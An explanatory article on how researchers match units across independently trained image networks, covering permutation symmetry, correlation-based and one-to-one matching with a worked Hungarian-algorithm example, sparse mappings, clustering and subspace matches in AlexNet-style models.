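# Matching units across independently trained vision networks

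## What it means for two networks to share a unit

An image network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and produces an output, usually a guess at what the picture shows. It is made of layers of units, which are small calculations that run side by side and whose numerical settings, called weights, are set by training. Networks that start from different random weights often end up about equally accurate. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and all four picked the right category for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images. The four networks might contain much the same units in a different order, or they might reach similar accuracy in unrelated ways. To find out which, researchers take a unit in one network and look for whatever behaves the same way in another.

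### Units, activation maps and the curve detector

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In many image networks that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Researchers say a unit fires when its output is above zero.

In a fully connected layer, each unit has one value per image. In a convolutional layer, each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so it checks for one pattern everywhere and produces a grid of values called an activation map. Lecture notes from Duke University count each position in the map as a separate neuron, while the literature on matching counts the whole channel, with all its positions, as one unit. The networks that Li and colleagues trained have 96 of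 these units in their first layer, each with a 55 by 55 map, and 256 in their fifth, each with a 13 by 13 map.

The best-known unit of this kind is the curve detector. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the units of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, largely by eye. They looked at the photographs that made a unit fire hardest, and they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image step by step until the unit fires as strongly as possible. In one early layer they found units that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. The companion article *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) counts ten of them in that layer.

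Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, whose designs differ a good deal from InceptionV1. They saw a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They found these features by inspection, call the evidence "anecdotal", and leave open whether such features are the exception or the rule. The evidence also concerns a kind of unit rather than individual units. Four networks can all have curve detectors even if some detectors in one have no counterpart at the same angle in another, and nobody can check for counterparts by eye across thousands of units.

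### Why unit numbers carry no meaning

It would be convenient if unit 379 in one network corresponded to unit 379 in another. A very small example shows why it doesn't. Take a layer with two inputs, p and q, and two units. Unit A computes ReLU(p − q), unit B computes ReLU(p + q − 1), and the network's output is 2A − B. With p = 3 and q = 1, A is 2, B is 3, and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. Now list B first and A second, and move the outgoing weights along with them, so that −1 multiplies the first unit and 2 the second. The output is −3 + 4, which is 1 again. The same holds for every other input, since all that has changed is the order in which the network adds two terms. (Swap the units but leave the outgoing weights where they were, and the output becomes 6 − 2 = 4. That is a different network.)

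Nothing in this depends on there being two units. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write a network with one hidden layer as

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, σ is the fixed function and aⱼ holds the unit's outgoing weights. A sum has no order, so any reshuffling of the index j gives the same function. This is the permutation symmetry of units. A layer of 96 units has 96! orderings, roughly 10 to the power 150, and every hidden layer of a simple stack adds its own. The symmetry covers convolutional channels too, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes. It does not cover everything that looks like a list of numbers: *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out that shuffling the spatial positions inside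 a convolution filter does change what the network computes.

The random starting weights determine which unit takes which role. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, explains why these weights have to be random. If every unit in a layer started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, every unit would compute the same value, receive the same correction at each training step, and stay identical to the others, so a layer of 256 units could do no more than a single unit. Random starting weights prevent this, but because they are drawn again for each run, a second run is no more likely to put a given curve detector at number 379 than at 380.

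One also can't match units by the size of their values. With ReLU, one can double the weights into unit A, so that it outputs 4 instead of 2, and halve its outgoing weight from 2 to 1, and the network's output stays at 1. Li and colleagues therefore compare units by correlation, which ignores scale. One can also split a unit into two copies that share its outgoing weight, or add a unit whose outgoing weight is zero, without changing the network's output. Theiss and colleagues catalogue these changes and several more. Two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function while a unit in one has two counterparts in the other, or none.

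It makes sense to look for matching units because a ReLU after a layer removes most of the freedom to mix its coordinates. Without a ReLU, as with word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model), any invertible transformation can mix the coordinates and the next set of weights can undo the mixing, so individual coordinates mean nothing in particular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that applying a function to each unit separately breaks this symmetry. The layer then has what the paper calls a privileged basis, in which the directions of single units are special and features have some incentive to line up with them, though they may not. So two networks may have the same units numbered differently, in which case one has to find the correspondence by running the same images through both networks and comparing the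 units' values.

### Three things that might recur

Saying that two networks share a unit is the strictest way to interpret a comparison between them. It means that some channel in the second network rises and falls with a given channel in the first, across images and across positions within each image.

A looser reading concerns directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case. Suppose, ignoring the ReLU, that one network has two uncorrelated units with values X and Y that vary equally, and another has two units with values (X + Y)/√2 and (X − Y)/√2. Each unit of the first network correlates with its nearest counterpart at only about 0.71, yet the two pairs carry the same information because they span the same plane. Matching individual units would therefore give two mediocre matches, while comparing the planes would give a perfect one.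 When Li and colleagues coined "convergent learning", they defined it to cover both individually similar features and small groups of features that span similar spaces.

An even looser claim is that the overall geometry recurs. To test this, one measures how similar a layer's whole response to one image is to its response to another, for every pair of images. These similarities form a square table with one row and one column per image, which can be compared between networks. Reordering the units leaves this table unchanged, and so does rotating the entire layer, which would destroy any correspondence between single units or small groups. Two networks' tables can therefore agree even if the networks share no units. The tables can also differ when a dozen units match almost perfectly, because the rest of the layer may not match.

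Theiss and colleagues studied how much a network's geometry can vary independently of the function it computes. They trained tiny ReLU networks on XOR, the rule that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. By adding redundant units, they could make networks that compute exactly the same function have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, and networks that compute different functions have highly correlated ones. Similar geometry alone is therefore weak evidence of similar computation. However, they constructed these examples in networks with a single hidden layer, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces such large mismatches between geometry and computation in large image networks.

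### Three ways for networks to differ

The strength of the evidence from a match also depends on how different the two networks were to begin with. The smallest difference is a change of random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. Architecture, data and task stay the same, so layer three in one network corresponds to layer three in the other, and a match rules out little more than the possibility that the unit arose by chance from one network's starting weights.

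When two networks have different architectures, their layers don't correspond one to one. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and a ResNet can have dozens, so a search for a unit's counterpart has to consider every depth. A match between such networks shows that the feature is not a by-product of one design.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) goes further by comparing models with different training objectives. Its eight models include a classifier trained on category labels, a model trained on images with captions, others trained on images without labels, and three image generators. The paper is motivated by the idea that some visual concepts belong to the visual world itself, so almost any successful model will learn them. A unit shared across these models would be hard to attribute to the labels. It might still come from the photographs, because four of the five recognition models and two of the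 three generators learned from ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers must distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, so a dog-snout unit that recurs in several ImageNet models may reflect the dataset more than anything about vision. This makes the few observations of familiar features in Places365 models useful.

### Mixed units and sparse dictionaries

So far each unit has stood for one feature, but many units stand for several. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They used feature visualisation to check whether some subtle visual property connects the three. It produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which suggested that none does. Researchers call such units polysemantic, though "mixed unit" is a plainer name.

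The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those directions to represent extra features, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This works for rare features because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. In a plausible example from InceptionV1, one layer has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. If two networks pack their features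 differently, both may contain a car feature that no single unit in either network isolates, and a search for matching units can miss it.

One way around this is to compare directions from a sparse dictionary instead of units. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, chosen so that any activation of the layer can be rebuilt from a few of them at a time. This means x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where x is the list of unit values at one image position, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and the amounts fᵢ(x) are zero for most i. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary by being trained to reproduce x with a penalty on the amounts fᵢ(x).

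The ten curve-detector units in InceptionV1 don't cover every orientation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the activations they reconstructed, and found directions that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. The network therefore has those detectors, but not as individual units. Gorton also examined a "double curve" unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two single-curve directions and a leftover double-curve direction. The leftover shrank as the sparsity penalty increased, as one would expect if it was a flaw of the SAE and not a real feature. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that offers examples rather than a systematic test.

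### What a recurring unit is evidence for

Matching units may have a practical use in training that runs on many machines at once. Li and colleagues mention that averaging the weights of separate copies works badly there, and matching the copies' units first might help. The larger reason to look for matches is that studying units is slow. Cammarata and Goh's group expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. If the family were an accident of one training run, most of that effort would be lost with the next model. A feature that turns up in many networks is less likely to be such an accident, and Olah and colleagues imagine, at the optimistic end, a "periodic table of visual features" that would carry over from model to model. If features mostly fail to recur, Olah and colleagues would instead focus on a handful of important models and hope those stop changing every year.

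Some researchers include recurrence across networks in their definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues prefer a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a unit, and they give curve detectors as an example. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

Finding that a unit recurs across networks doesn't establish what it does. Two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a more elaborate detector for dog bodies, which would fire on many of the same photographs. A similar problem arises with the curve unit that Cammarata and colleagues examined most closely. Many of the images that excite it most are pictures of clocks, so a clock detector in another network would presumably correlate with it to some degree.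 To argue that the unit detects curves, they needed evidence beyond its top images. They labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's response, traced which parts of an image drove it, and drew artificial curves of every orientation, some of which excited it to 24 standard deviations above its average.

Curve detectors in many models, including models trained on Places365, are also mildly excited by short lines at right angles to the curve. There is no agreed explanation for this "combing". It may help detect wheel spokes, clock markings or fur, or it may be a side effect of the easiest way to build a curve detector from earlier units. Cammarata and colleagues list these possibilities without choosing one.

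## One-to-one matching by correlated activations

Li and colleagues based their four networks on AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. AlexNet's designers split it across two graphics processors, so in some layers each unit received input from only half of the layer below. Li's group removed this division because they wanted any grouping among units to arise from training. They changed little else, and all four networks come close to the original's accuracy of 59.3%. None is noticeably more accurate than the others, so a poor training run can't explain why one network has a unit that another lacks.

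### Correlating every unit with every other

The procedure starts by running the same photographs through two networks and recording each unit's activations. Li and colleagues used the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, on which the networks had not trained. They recorded one value per position in each photograph, which gave about 151 million values for each conv1 unit and about 8.5 million for each conv5 unit.

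They then compare unit i in one network with unit j in the same layer of the other, using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

cᵢⱼ = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢ τⱼ).

Here Xᵢ and Yⱼ are the two units' values for the same image at the same position, μᵢ and νⱼ are their averages, σᵢ and τⱼ are their standard deviations, and E is the average over all images and positions. The product in the numerator is positive when both units are above their own averages or both are below. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the units' scales, so the result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when one unit's value is an increasing linear function of the other's, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

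Because the formula compares units position by position, the correlation can be low even for two units that most people would say detect the same thing. For example, two first-layer units may both detect vertical edges, one in the middle of its small window and the other near the side. Their activation maps are then shifted copies of each other.

The result is a 96 by 96 table of correlations for conv1 and a 384 by 384 table, or 147,456 correlations, for each of conv3 and conv4. The method compares units only within the same layer, so it would miss a feature that one network computes in conv3 and the other in conv4.

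### Choosing partners

There are several ways to get from such a table to a list of pairs, and they can disagree. Take a layer of three units, A1 to A3 in one network and B1 to B3 in the other, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Semi-matching takes the largest entry in each row. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B2, and no unit matches B3. The average correlation is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. Taking the largest entry in each column instead gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.73, so the score depends on which network one starts from.

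One-to-one matching uses each unit once and makes the total as large as possible. With three units in each network, there are six complete pairings. The best is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.8 and an average of 0.6. A2's score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3 because B1, which behaves much like it, is matched to A1, where the correlation is slightly higher. A3 is matched to B3 instead of B2, the unit it correlates with most. Pairing A3 with B2 would leave A2 with B3, at 0.1, and reduce the total to 1.7. A one-to-one matching may therefore give a unit a weaker match than it could have had, because doing so raises the total for the layer. As Li and colleagues point out, semi-matching always scores at least as high, since it maximises the same total but can use a unit in the other network more than once.

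A more cautious rule keeps only mutual nearest neighbours. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) states the rule for general k, keeping the pair (u, v) if v is among the k units of network B most similar to u, and u is among the k units of network A most similar to v. With k = 1, the table yields A1–B1 and A3–B2. A2 drops out because its most similar unit is B1, whose own most similar unit is A1. B3 drops out because its most similar unit is A3, whose own most similar unit is B2. The rule discards one-sided matches but sets no minimum correlation. With k = 2, it would keep five pairs in a layer this small, including A2–B2, which have a correlation of 0.3.

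Reordering one network's units to line up with another's requires a one-to-one matching, because each unit must go in exactly one place. Semi-matching is better for finding out whether a feature exists anywhere in the other layer, because A2 can keep its best match even if another unit has the same one. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) sets up the problem for layers of unequal width, with p units in one and q in the other. A one-to-one matching then leaves at least |p − q| units unmatched, however similar the two layers are.

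### Finding the best one-to-one matching

Checking every possible matching is feasible for three units but not for 96. Li and colleagues write that they turned the correlations into a weighted graph and found the best matching with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm. This looks like a slip, which is surprising because John Hopcroft is one of the paper's authors. Hopcroft–Karp finds a matching with as many pairs as possible but does not use weights. Any unit can pair with any unit in the other network, so all 96! complete matchings have the maximum number of pairs, and the algorithm could return any of them.

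Finding the pairing with the largest total is the assignment problem, and the classic solution is the Hungarian algorithm, published by Harold Kuhn in 1955. It assigns each unit a number, called its potential, so that the potentials of any A unit and any B unit add up to at least their correlation. The sum of all the potentials is then an upper limit on the total of any one-to-one matching. If the algorithm finds a matching in which every pair's potentials add up to exactly its correlation, that matching reaches the limit, so no other matching can have a larger total.

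On the table above it runs as follows.

1. Start each A unit at its row's largest entry (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and each B unit at 0. The potentials sum to 2.4. The pairs whose potentials exactly equal their correlation are A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B2, so the algorithm can pair A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, but A2 has nowhere to go.
2. A1 and A2 compete for B1. Lower both their potentials by 0.5 and raise B1's by 0.5, which is the smallest change that opens a new option. The sum falls to 1.9, and A2–B2 becomes available. A3 already holds B2.
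3. Now A1, A2 and A3 compete for B1 and B2. Lower the three A potentials by 0.1 and raise those of B1 and B2 by 0.1. The sum falls to 1.8 and A3–B3 becomes available. A3 moves to B3, A2 takes B2, and every unit has a partner.

The matching totals 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.8, the same as the potentials, so no other pairing can beat it.

The published numbers suggest that the code solved the weighted problem, whatever the text calls the method. In the notebook that accompanies the paper, Li and colleagues obtain an average conv1 correlation of 0.66 from one-to-one matching, far higher than expected from an arbitrary pairing. The notebook's log shows that matching took about 11 seconds for 96 units, 208 seconds for 256 and around 700 for 384, so quadrupling the number of units multiplied the time by about 63. Efficient versions of the Hungarian algorithm take time proportional to the cube of the number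 of units, which predicts a factor of 64, whereas the worst-case bound for Hopcroft–Karp predicts 32.

The later paper *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) correctly describes the same objective as a linear sum assignment problem and solves it with the Hungarian algorithm. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, another exact method, from the software library SciPy.

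### How well Net1 matches Net2

Li and colleagues call their networks Net1 to Net4 and give detailed results for the first two. The averages below, and the share of units that get an equally good partner under both rules, come from their notebook. The last column comes from the paper.

| Layer | Units | Average, semi-matching | Average, one-to-one | Same result under both | No partner above 0.5 |
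|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% | 75% |

In the first layer, about five units in six have a reasonably similar counterpart, but in conv4 only about 30 of the 384 do. Correlations also vary widely within a layer. In conv1, the best pairs correlate at nearly 1 and the worst at around 0.3. Li and colleagues compared the eight best and eight worst pairs in each layer using the image patches that excite each unit most. The best pairs are near-perfect counterparts, but the worst have little in common. Li and colleagues conclude that some features are rare and not every network learns them.

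Matches get worse from conv1 to conv4 and then partly recover in conv5, which still does worse than conv2 and conv3 by every measure except the agreement between the two rules. The paper slightly misdescribes this trend by putting the highest matches in conv1 and conv5, with worse ones in between. The authors suggest that the worse matches in the middle layers may be related to earlier evidence that intermediate layers are harder to optimise.

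Forcing the matching to be one-to-one lowers the average correlation only slightly, by about 0.04 in conv1. The drop comes from the 26 conv1 units whose match changes. They lose about 0.15 on average, and some lose much more. Li suggests that the two networks may have different numbers of units for the same thing. If six units in Net1 and five in Net2 represent human faces, five of the six can be matched well, and the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit. A2 in the worked table is in the same position.

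These results come from one of the six possible pairs of networks, so they don't show how much the percentages would change with a different pair of seeds.

### Checking the measure

Correlation only picks up a tendency to rise and fall together along a straight line. Imagine a unit that fires when its counterpart is moderately active and goes silent when the counterpart is either off or very active. One could predict the first unit perfectly from the second, yet their correlation might be close to zero. Mutual information would detect the relation. It measures how much one learns about one unit's value from knowing the other's:

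I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values a and b, p(a, b) is how often they occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs at all. If the units are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

Li and colleagues estimated this from 60,000 randomly sampled activations, sorting the values into bins that each held 5% of them, with an extra bin for values at or near zero, which ReLU units often output. They then repeated the matching. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same, and Li and colleagues judged the results qualitatively the same overall. The comparison they show covers conv1 and conv2, the layers that match best. It supports the good pairs in those layers but doesn't show whether some of the 92% of conv4 units without a partner have one that correlation misses.

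Li and colleagues also compared the units' average activations, which differ by a factor of ten to a hundred within a layer. When they sorted each network's averages from highest to lowest, the four curves nearly coincided, but the units at a given rank were different, so ranking units by average activation would not match them. The two most active conv1 units in Net1 respond to plain patches of black or light blue, and none of the top eight in Net2 or Net3 does. The most active edge detector is horizontal in Net1 and Net4 but vertical in Net2 and Net3. Similar units can also have very different averages. In conv2, a detector for horizontal lines averages 121.8 in Net1, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average about 27. Comparing raw values would make these units look very different, which is a good practical reason to use correlation.

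Some of the ranking has a common cause. Units that respond to broad, smooth patterns tend to be more active than units that respond to fine detail, because natural photographs contain more energy at coarse scales. This may explain why the curves look alike even though the individual units don't match.

### What the 0.5 threshold decides

The figure of 92% depends heavily on the cutoff of 0.5, which Li and colleagues describe as a "modest threshold". The square of a correlation is the share of one unit's variance that a linear prediction from the other explains, which is a quarter at 0.5 and about half at 0.7. The average best partner in conv4 correlates at 0.37, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably have counted most of that layer's unmatched units as matched. In conv1 it would have left almost no units unmatched. The averages are therefore safer to quote than the percentages, though both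 decline from conv1 to conv4.

The correlation between two units also depends on whether their activations are recorded before or after the ReLU. Li's group used the values after it, and *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) notes that one can equally use the values before it. If two units' values before the ReLU are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation drops to about 0.43 once the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The choice can therefore determine whether a pair of units meets a fixed correlation threshold.

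The choice of images can matter even more. Suppose unit A outputs 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, while unit B outputs 1 for dogs and cars and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the images show dogs, another 10% show cars and none shows both, the units correlate at 0.67 and pass. If the share of cars rises to 30%, the correlation falls to 0.41, and if there are no cars it is exactly 1, although neither unit has changed. A correlation describes how two units behave on one collection of photographs, and ImageNet, which includes many kinds of dog, gives a lot of weight to differences that involve dogs.

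Li and colleagues used photographs the networks had not seen, but Jordan and colleagues compute their correlations on training data. So does *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), which applies one-to-one matching to the classifier ResNet-18 and to masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Both networks in a pair have already fitted the training images, so their units may match less closely on new ones.

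### Why a unit may have no partner

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the other network never learned the feature, but the feature may also be spread over several units. If a feature is the sum of k independent units that contribute equally, it correlates with each of them at 1/√k. This gives 0.71 for two units, as in the previous section's example, exactly 0.5 for four, and 0.45 for five. A feature spread evenly over four or more units therefore fails the test even if the other network represents it perfectly.

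The table of correlations between the two networks does not directly distinguish these explanations, because both produce a row with no large entry. Telling them apart requires trying to predict the unit from several units at once, which Li's group went on to do with a sparse mapping.

When one network has more units for a feature than the other, a surplus unit such as the sixth face detector still has a close counterpart, so it scores well in semi-matching and badly only in one-to-one matching. Plain duplication can't explain why 92% of conv4 units have no partner correlated above 0.5, because that measure already lets several units share a partner. Either Net2 lacks the features, or it splits them over several units, or the comparison misses their counterparts because they are in another layer, are shifted in position, or are related in a way that correlation doesn't detect.

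### Later networks and the level of chance

The four networks Li and colleagues studied all used the AlexNet design, which was then three years old. Others have since applied the matching to newer designs, mostly to line up two networks' units before averaging their weights. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* plots the mean correlation between units with the same index in each layer, which rises sharply after alignment. We would expect this if the networks share units in a different order, but the paper describes the result as matching a subset of highly correlated features, not whole layers.

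Jordan and colleagues, who study several designs including VGG and the ResNets, give about 0.4 as a typical correlation between matched units. Li's averages for conv3 to conv5 lie between 0.34 and 0.45, so units in newer designs don't seem to match much better or worse than units in those layers. The comparison is loose because Jordan's group use values before the ReLU and their figure is a rule of thumb.

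Residual connections in a ResNet add the outputs of different layers unit by unit, so unit 12 of one layer is summed with unit 12 of a later layer. Anyone who reorders the units has to use the same order for every layer that feeds into the same running sum, or the network will compute something else. This restricts which matchings one can use to merge networks, but it doesn't matter if one only wants to know which units are alike.

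Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) argue in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* that the field has typically examined a few models with one set of images, one measure of similarity and at one point after training. Most of this criticism applies to the 2015 study, although Li's group did check correlation against mutual information. Kapoor and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of layers across dozens of vision models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that one-to-one matching and a softer variant of it both score meaningfully above chance, and that early layers tend to match early layers and late layers late ones.

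Li and colleagues give no chance level for these correlations. Matching selects for high correlations, so the average will be positive even for unrelated data, though with 50,000 images this effect should amount to a few hundredths at most. A more serious worry is that unrelated units in image networks may still correlate, for instance because many of them respond weakly to blank sky and strongly to texture. Some of the weakest conv1 matches, with correlations around 0.3, may be due only to this kind of similarity.

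*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) contains a more careful test, on multimodal language models that processed episodes of the television series *Friends*. It examines whether features that track human brain activity match between models, and scores them by one-to-one matching on absolute correlation. To find the chance level, the study shifts all of one model's activations in time by the same amount, so that they no longer line up with the other model's, and solves the matching again for each shift. This repetition is essential because it gives the shifted data the same benefit from the search for high correlations as the real data. The study also matches 30 randomly chosen sets of features, and none of them reached the real score in any pair of models.

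For still images, the equivalent of the shift is to shuffle the photographs shown to one network. Shuffling also removes any correlation due to a shared response to texture or brightness, so units with only this in common would still score above the shuffled baseline. Controls closer to the random feature sets, such as matching against the units of an untrained network, would be stricter.

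## Matching small groups of units

A unit with no close match in another network may have several partial matches that match it in combination. To find them, Li and colleagues tried to predict each unit of Net2 from a weighted sum of Net1's units in the same layer, using as few of those units as possible. If three units are enough, the two networks may have divided the same few features differently, but a prediction that needs all 96 doesn't identify a counterpart.

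### Sparse mapping layers

They looked for the table of weights W that minimises

E‖y − Wx‖² + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|.

Here x and y list the values of Net1's and Net2's units at the same position of the same image, and E is the average over images and positions. The weight wᵢⱼ sets how much Net1's unit j contributes to the prediction of Net2's unit i. The sum of absolute weights is called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. A Net1 unit keeps a non-zero weight only if that weight reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. One-to-one matching is the special case in which each row and column of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

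In a convolutional layer, W is a 1×1 convolution, which ignores neighbouring positions. W resembles the "stitching layers" that other researchers use to join the front of one network to the back of another. Li and colleagues first normalized every unit to the same mean and standard deviation so that errors on the most active units would not dominate the total error.

These are the average prediction errors for four strengths of the penalty:

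| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The penalty in the last column should be strong enough to push practically all the weights to zero, so the error of about 0.5 there is probably what a mapping with no predictive power would get. If so, the unpenalised mapping explains about two-thirds of the variance in conv1, a little over a quarter in conv2, and almost none in conv4 and conv5.

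For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a penalty of 10⁻²·⁶, or about 0.0025. The mapping then uses an average of 4.7 Net1 units to predict each Net2 unit, with an error of 0.235, which means it explains slightly more than half the variance. For conv2 they chose 10⁻³, which gives an average of 2.5 units and an error of 0.392. They did not pursue the mapping for conv3 to conv5, where it predicted poorly even without a penalty, and they write that they do not yet fully understand why.

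Poor training is probably part of the reason the unpenalised mapping does badly in later layers. Adding a weak penalty reduces the error in every layer, for example from 0.478 to 0.423 in conv4. No penalty can improve on the best unpenalised fit to the same data, and overfitting is an unlikely explanation with so many activations to fit. The one-to-one matches also imply that a better mapping exists. In conv4 their average correlation is 0.34, so predicting each unit from its assigned partner alone would explain at least 0.34², or about 12%, of the variance. The unpenalised mapping could have used the same partners, but it explains only about 2%. It had evidently not found the best weights after 4,500 training steps, so its failure doesn't show that the networks' later layers have different features.

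### A code that is partly local

Li and colleagues relate their results to an old debate about whether networks represent each feature with one unit (a local code) or with a pattern across many (a distributed code). They would infer a local code if every unit had a close one-to-one match, and a fully distributed code if prediction needed a dense mixture of all the units. They conclude that the first two layers mix a local code with a "slightly distributed" one, in which a few units together represent a feature.

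The evidence for this is better in conv1 than in conv2. One-to-one matching in conv2 has an average correlation of 0.51, so single partners explain at least 26% of the variance. The sparse mapping, with 2.5 units per prediction, explains about 24%. The additional units bring no benefit in these figures, partly because the L1 penalty shrinks the weights it keeps as well as removing others. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), which predicts biological neurons from the units of vision models, uses the penalty only to select units and then refits their weights. It also finds that trained models are generally easier to distinguish from untrained ones when only a few units may contribute, which is a good reason to prefer sparse predictions.

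### Clustering the units of both networks

A sparse mapping treats each predicted unit separately. To see which units belong together, Li and colleagues put the units of both networks, 192 in total for conv1, into one table. Its entries are the prediction weights between units of different networks, and zeros between different units of the same network. Their algorithm joins the two units with the largest weight, treats the pair as a single item, and repeats. It compares clusters by the average weight between their members. After 191 steps, all the conv1 units are in one tree.

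Most of the smallest clusters in the tree contain one unit from each network. The design of the table almost guarantees this, because two units of the same network have a weight of zero between them and won't pair up while positive weights remain. The larger clusters are more informative. Li and colleagues show two with four units from each network, where several units from one network help to predict those from the other.

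Li and colleagues also tried spectral clustering, which uses correlations instead of prediction weights and so doesn't depend on the mapping that failed in later layers. It treats units as nodes in a graph and links any two whose correlation exceeds a threshold, whether or not they belong to the same network. The eigenvectors of a matrix describing these links give each unit a set of coordinates, with strongly linked units getting similar ones. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups units that lie close together. Li and colleagues started with 40 clusters in conv1 and 100 in each later layer, then split the large ones again.

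One of the clusters has four Net1 units and three Net2 units that respond to green objects. Another has three units from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. Unequal groups like the green one fit the paper's earlier suggestion that two networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. Other clusters contain units from only one network.

A cluster of correlated units may not carry the same information in both networks. For example, four green detectors in one network might distinguish shades that three green detectors in the other do not. Checking this requires a criterion for when two groups are equivalent.

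### Groups that span the same subspace

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed such a criterion in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. The paper, also co-authored by John Hopcroft, calls the earlier methods "somewhat heuristic". It represents each unit by its activation vector, the list of the unit's outputs on all the test inputs. It represents a group of units by its span, the set of all weighted sums of the group's activation vectors. It uses spans because the next layer receives only weighted sums, so that layer can get the same information from any two groups with the same span.

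A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form an ε-match if

dist(zₓ, span(Y)) ≤ ε|zₓ| for every unit x in X, and
dist(zᵧ, span(X)) ≤ ε|zᵧ| for every unit y in Y.

Here zₓ and zᵧ are activation vectors, |zₓ| is the length of zₓ, and dist is the length of the residual left by the best weighted sum. At ε = 0 the spans must be identical. The table converts other values of ε into more familiar terms. The cosine in the last column equals the correlation if the vectors have mean zero.

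| ε | Share of squared length left unexplained | Cosine with the best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | 75% | 0.50 |

If two pairs of groups are ε-matches, then so is their union, because enlarging a group never makes it harder to reproduce a vector from it. Every pair of layers therefore has a single largest match, called the maximum match, which contains all the others. Wang and colleagues score two layers by the share of their units that belong to the maximum match.

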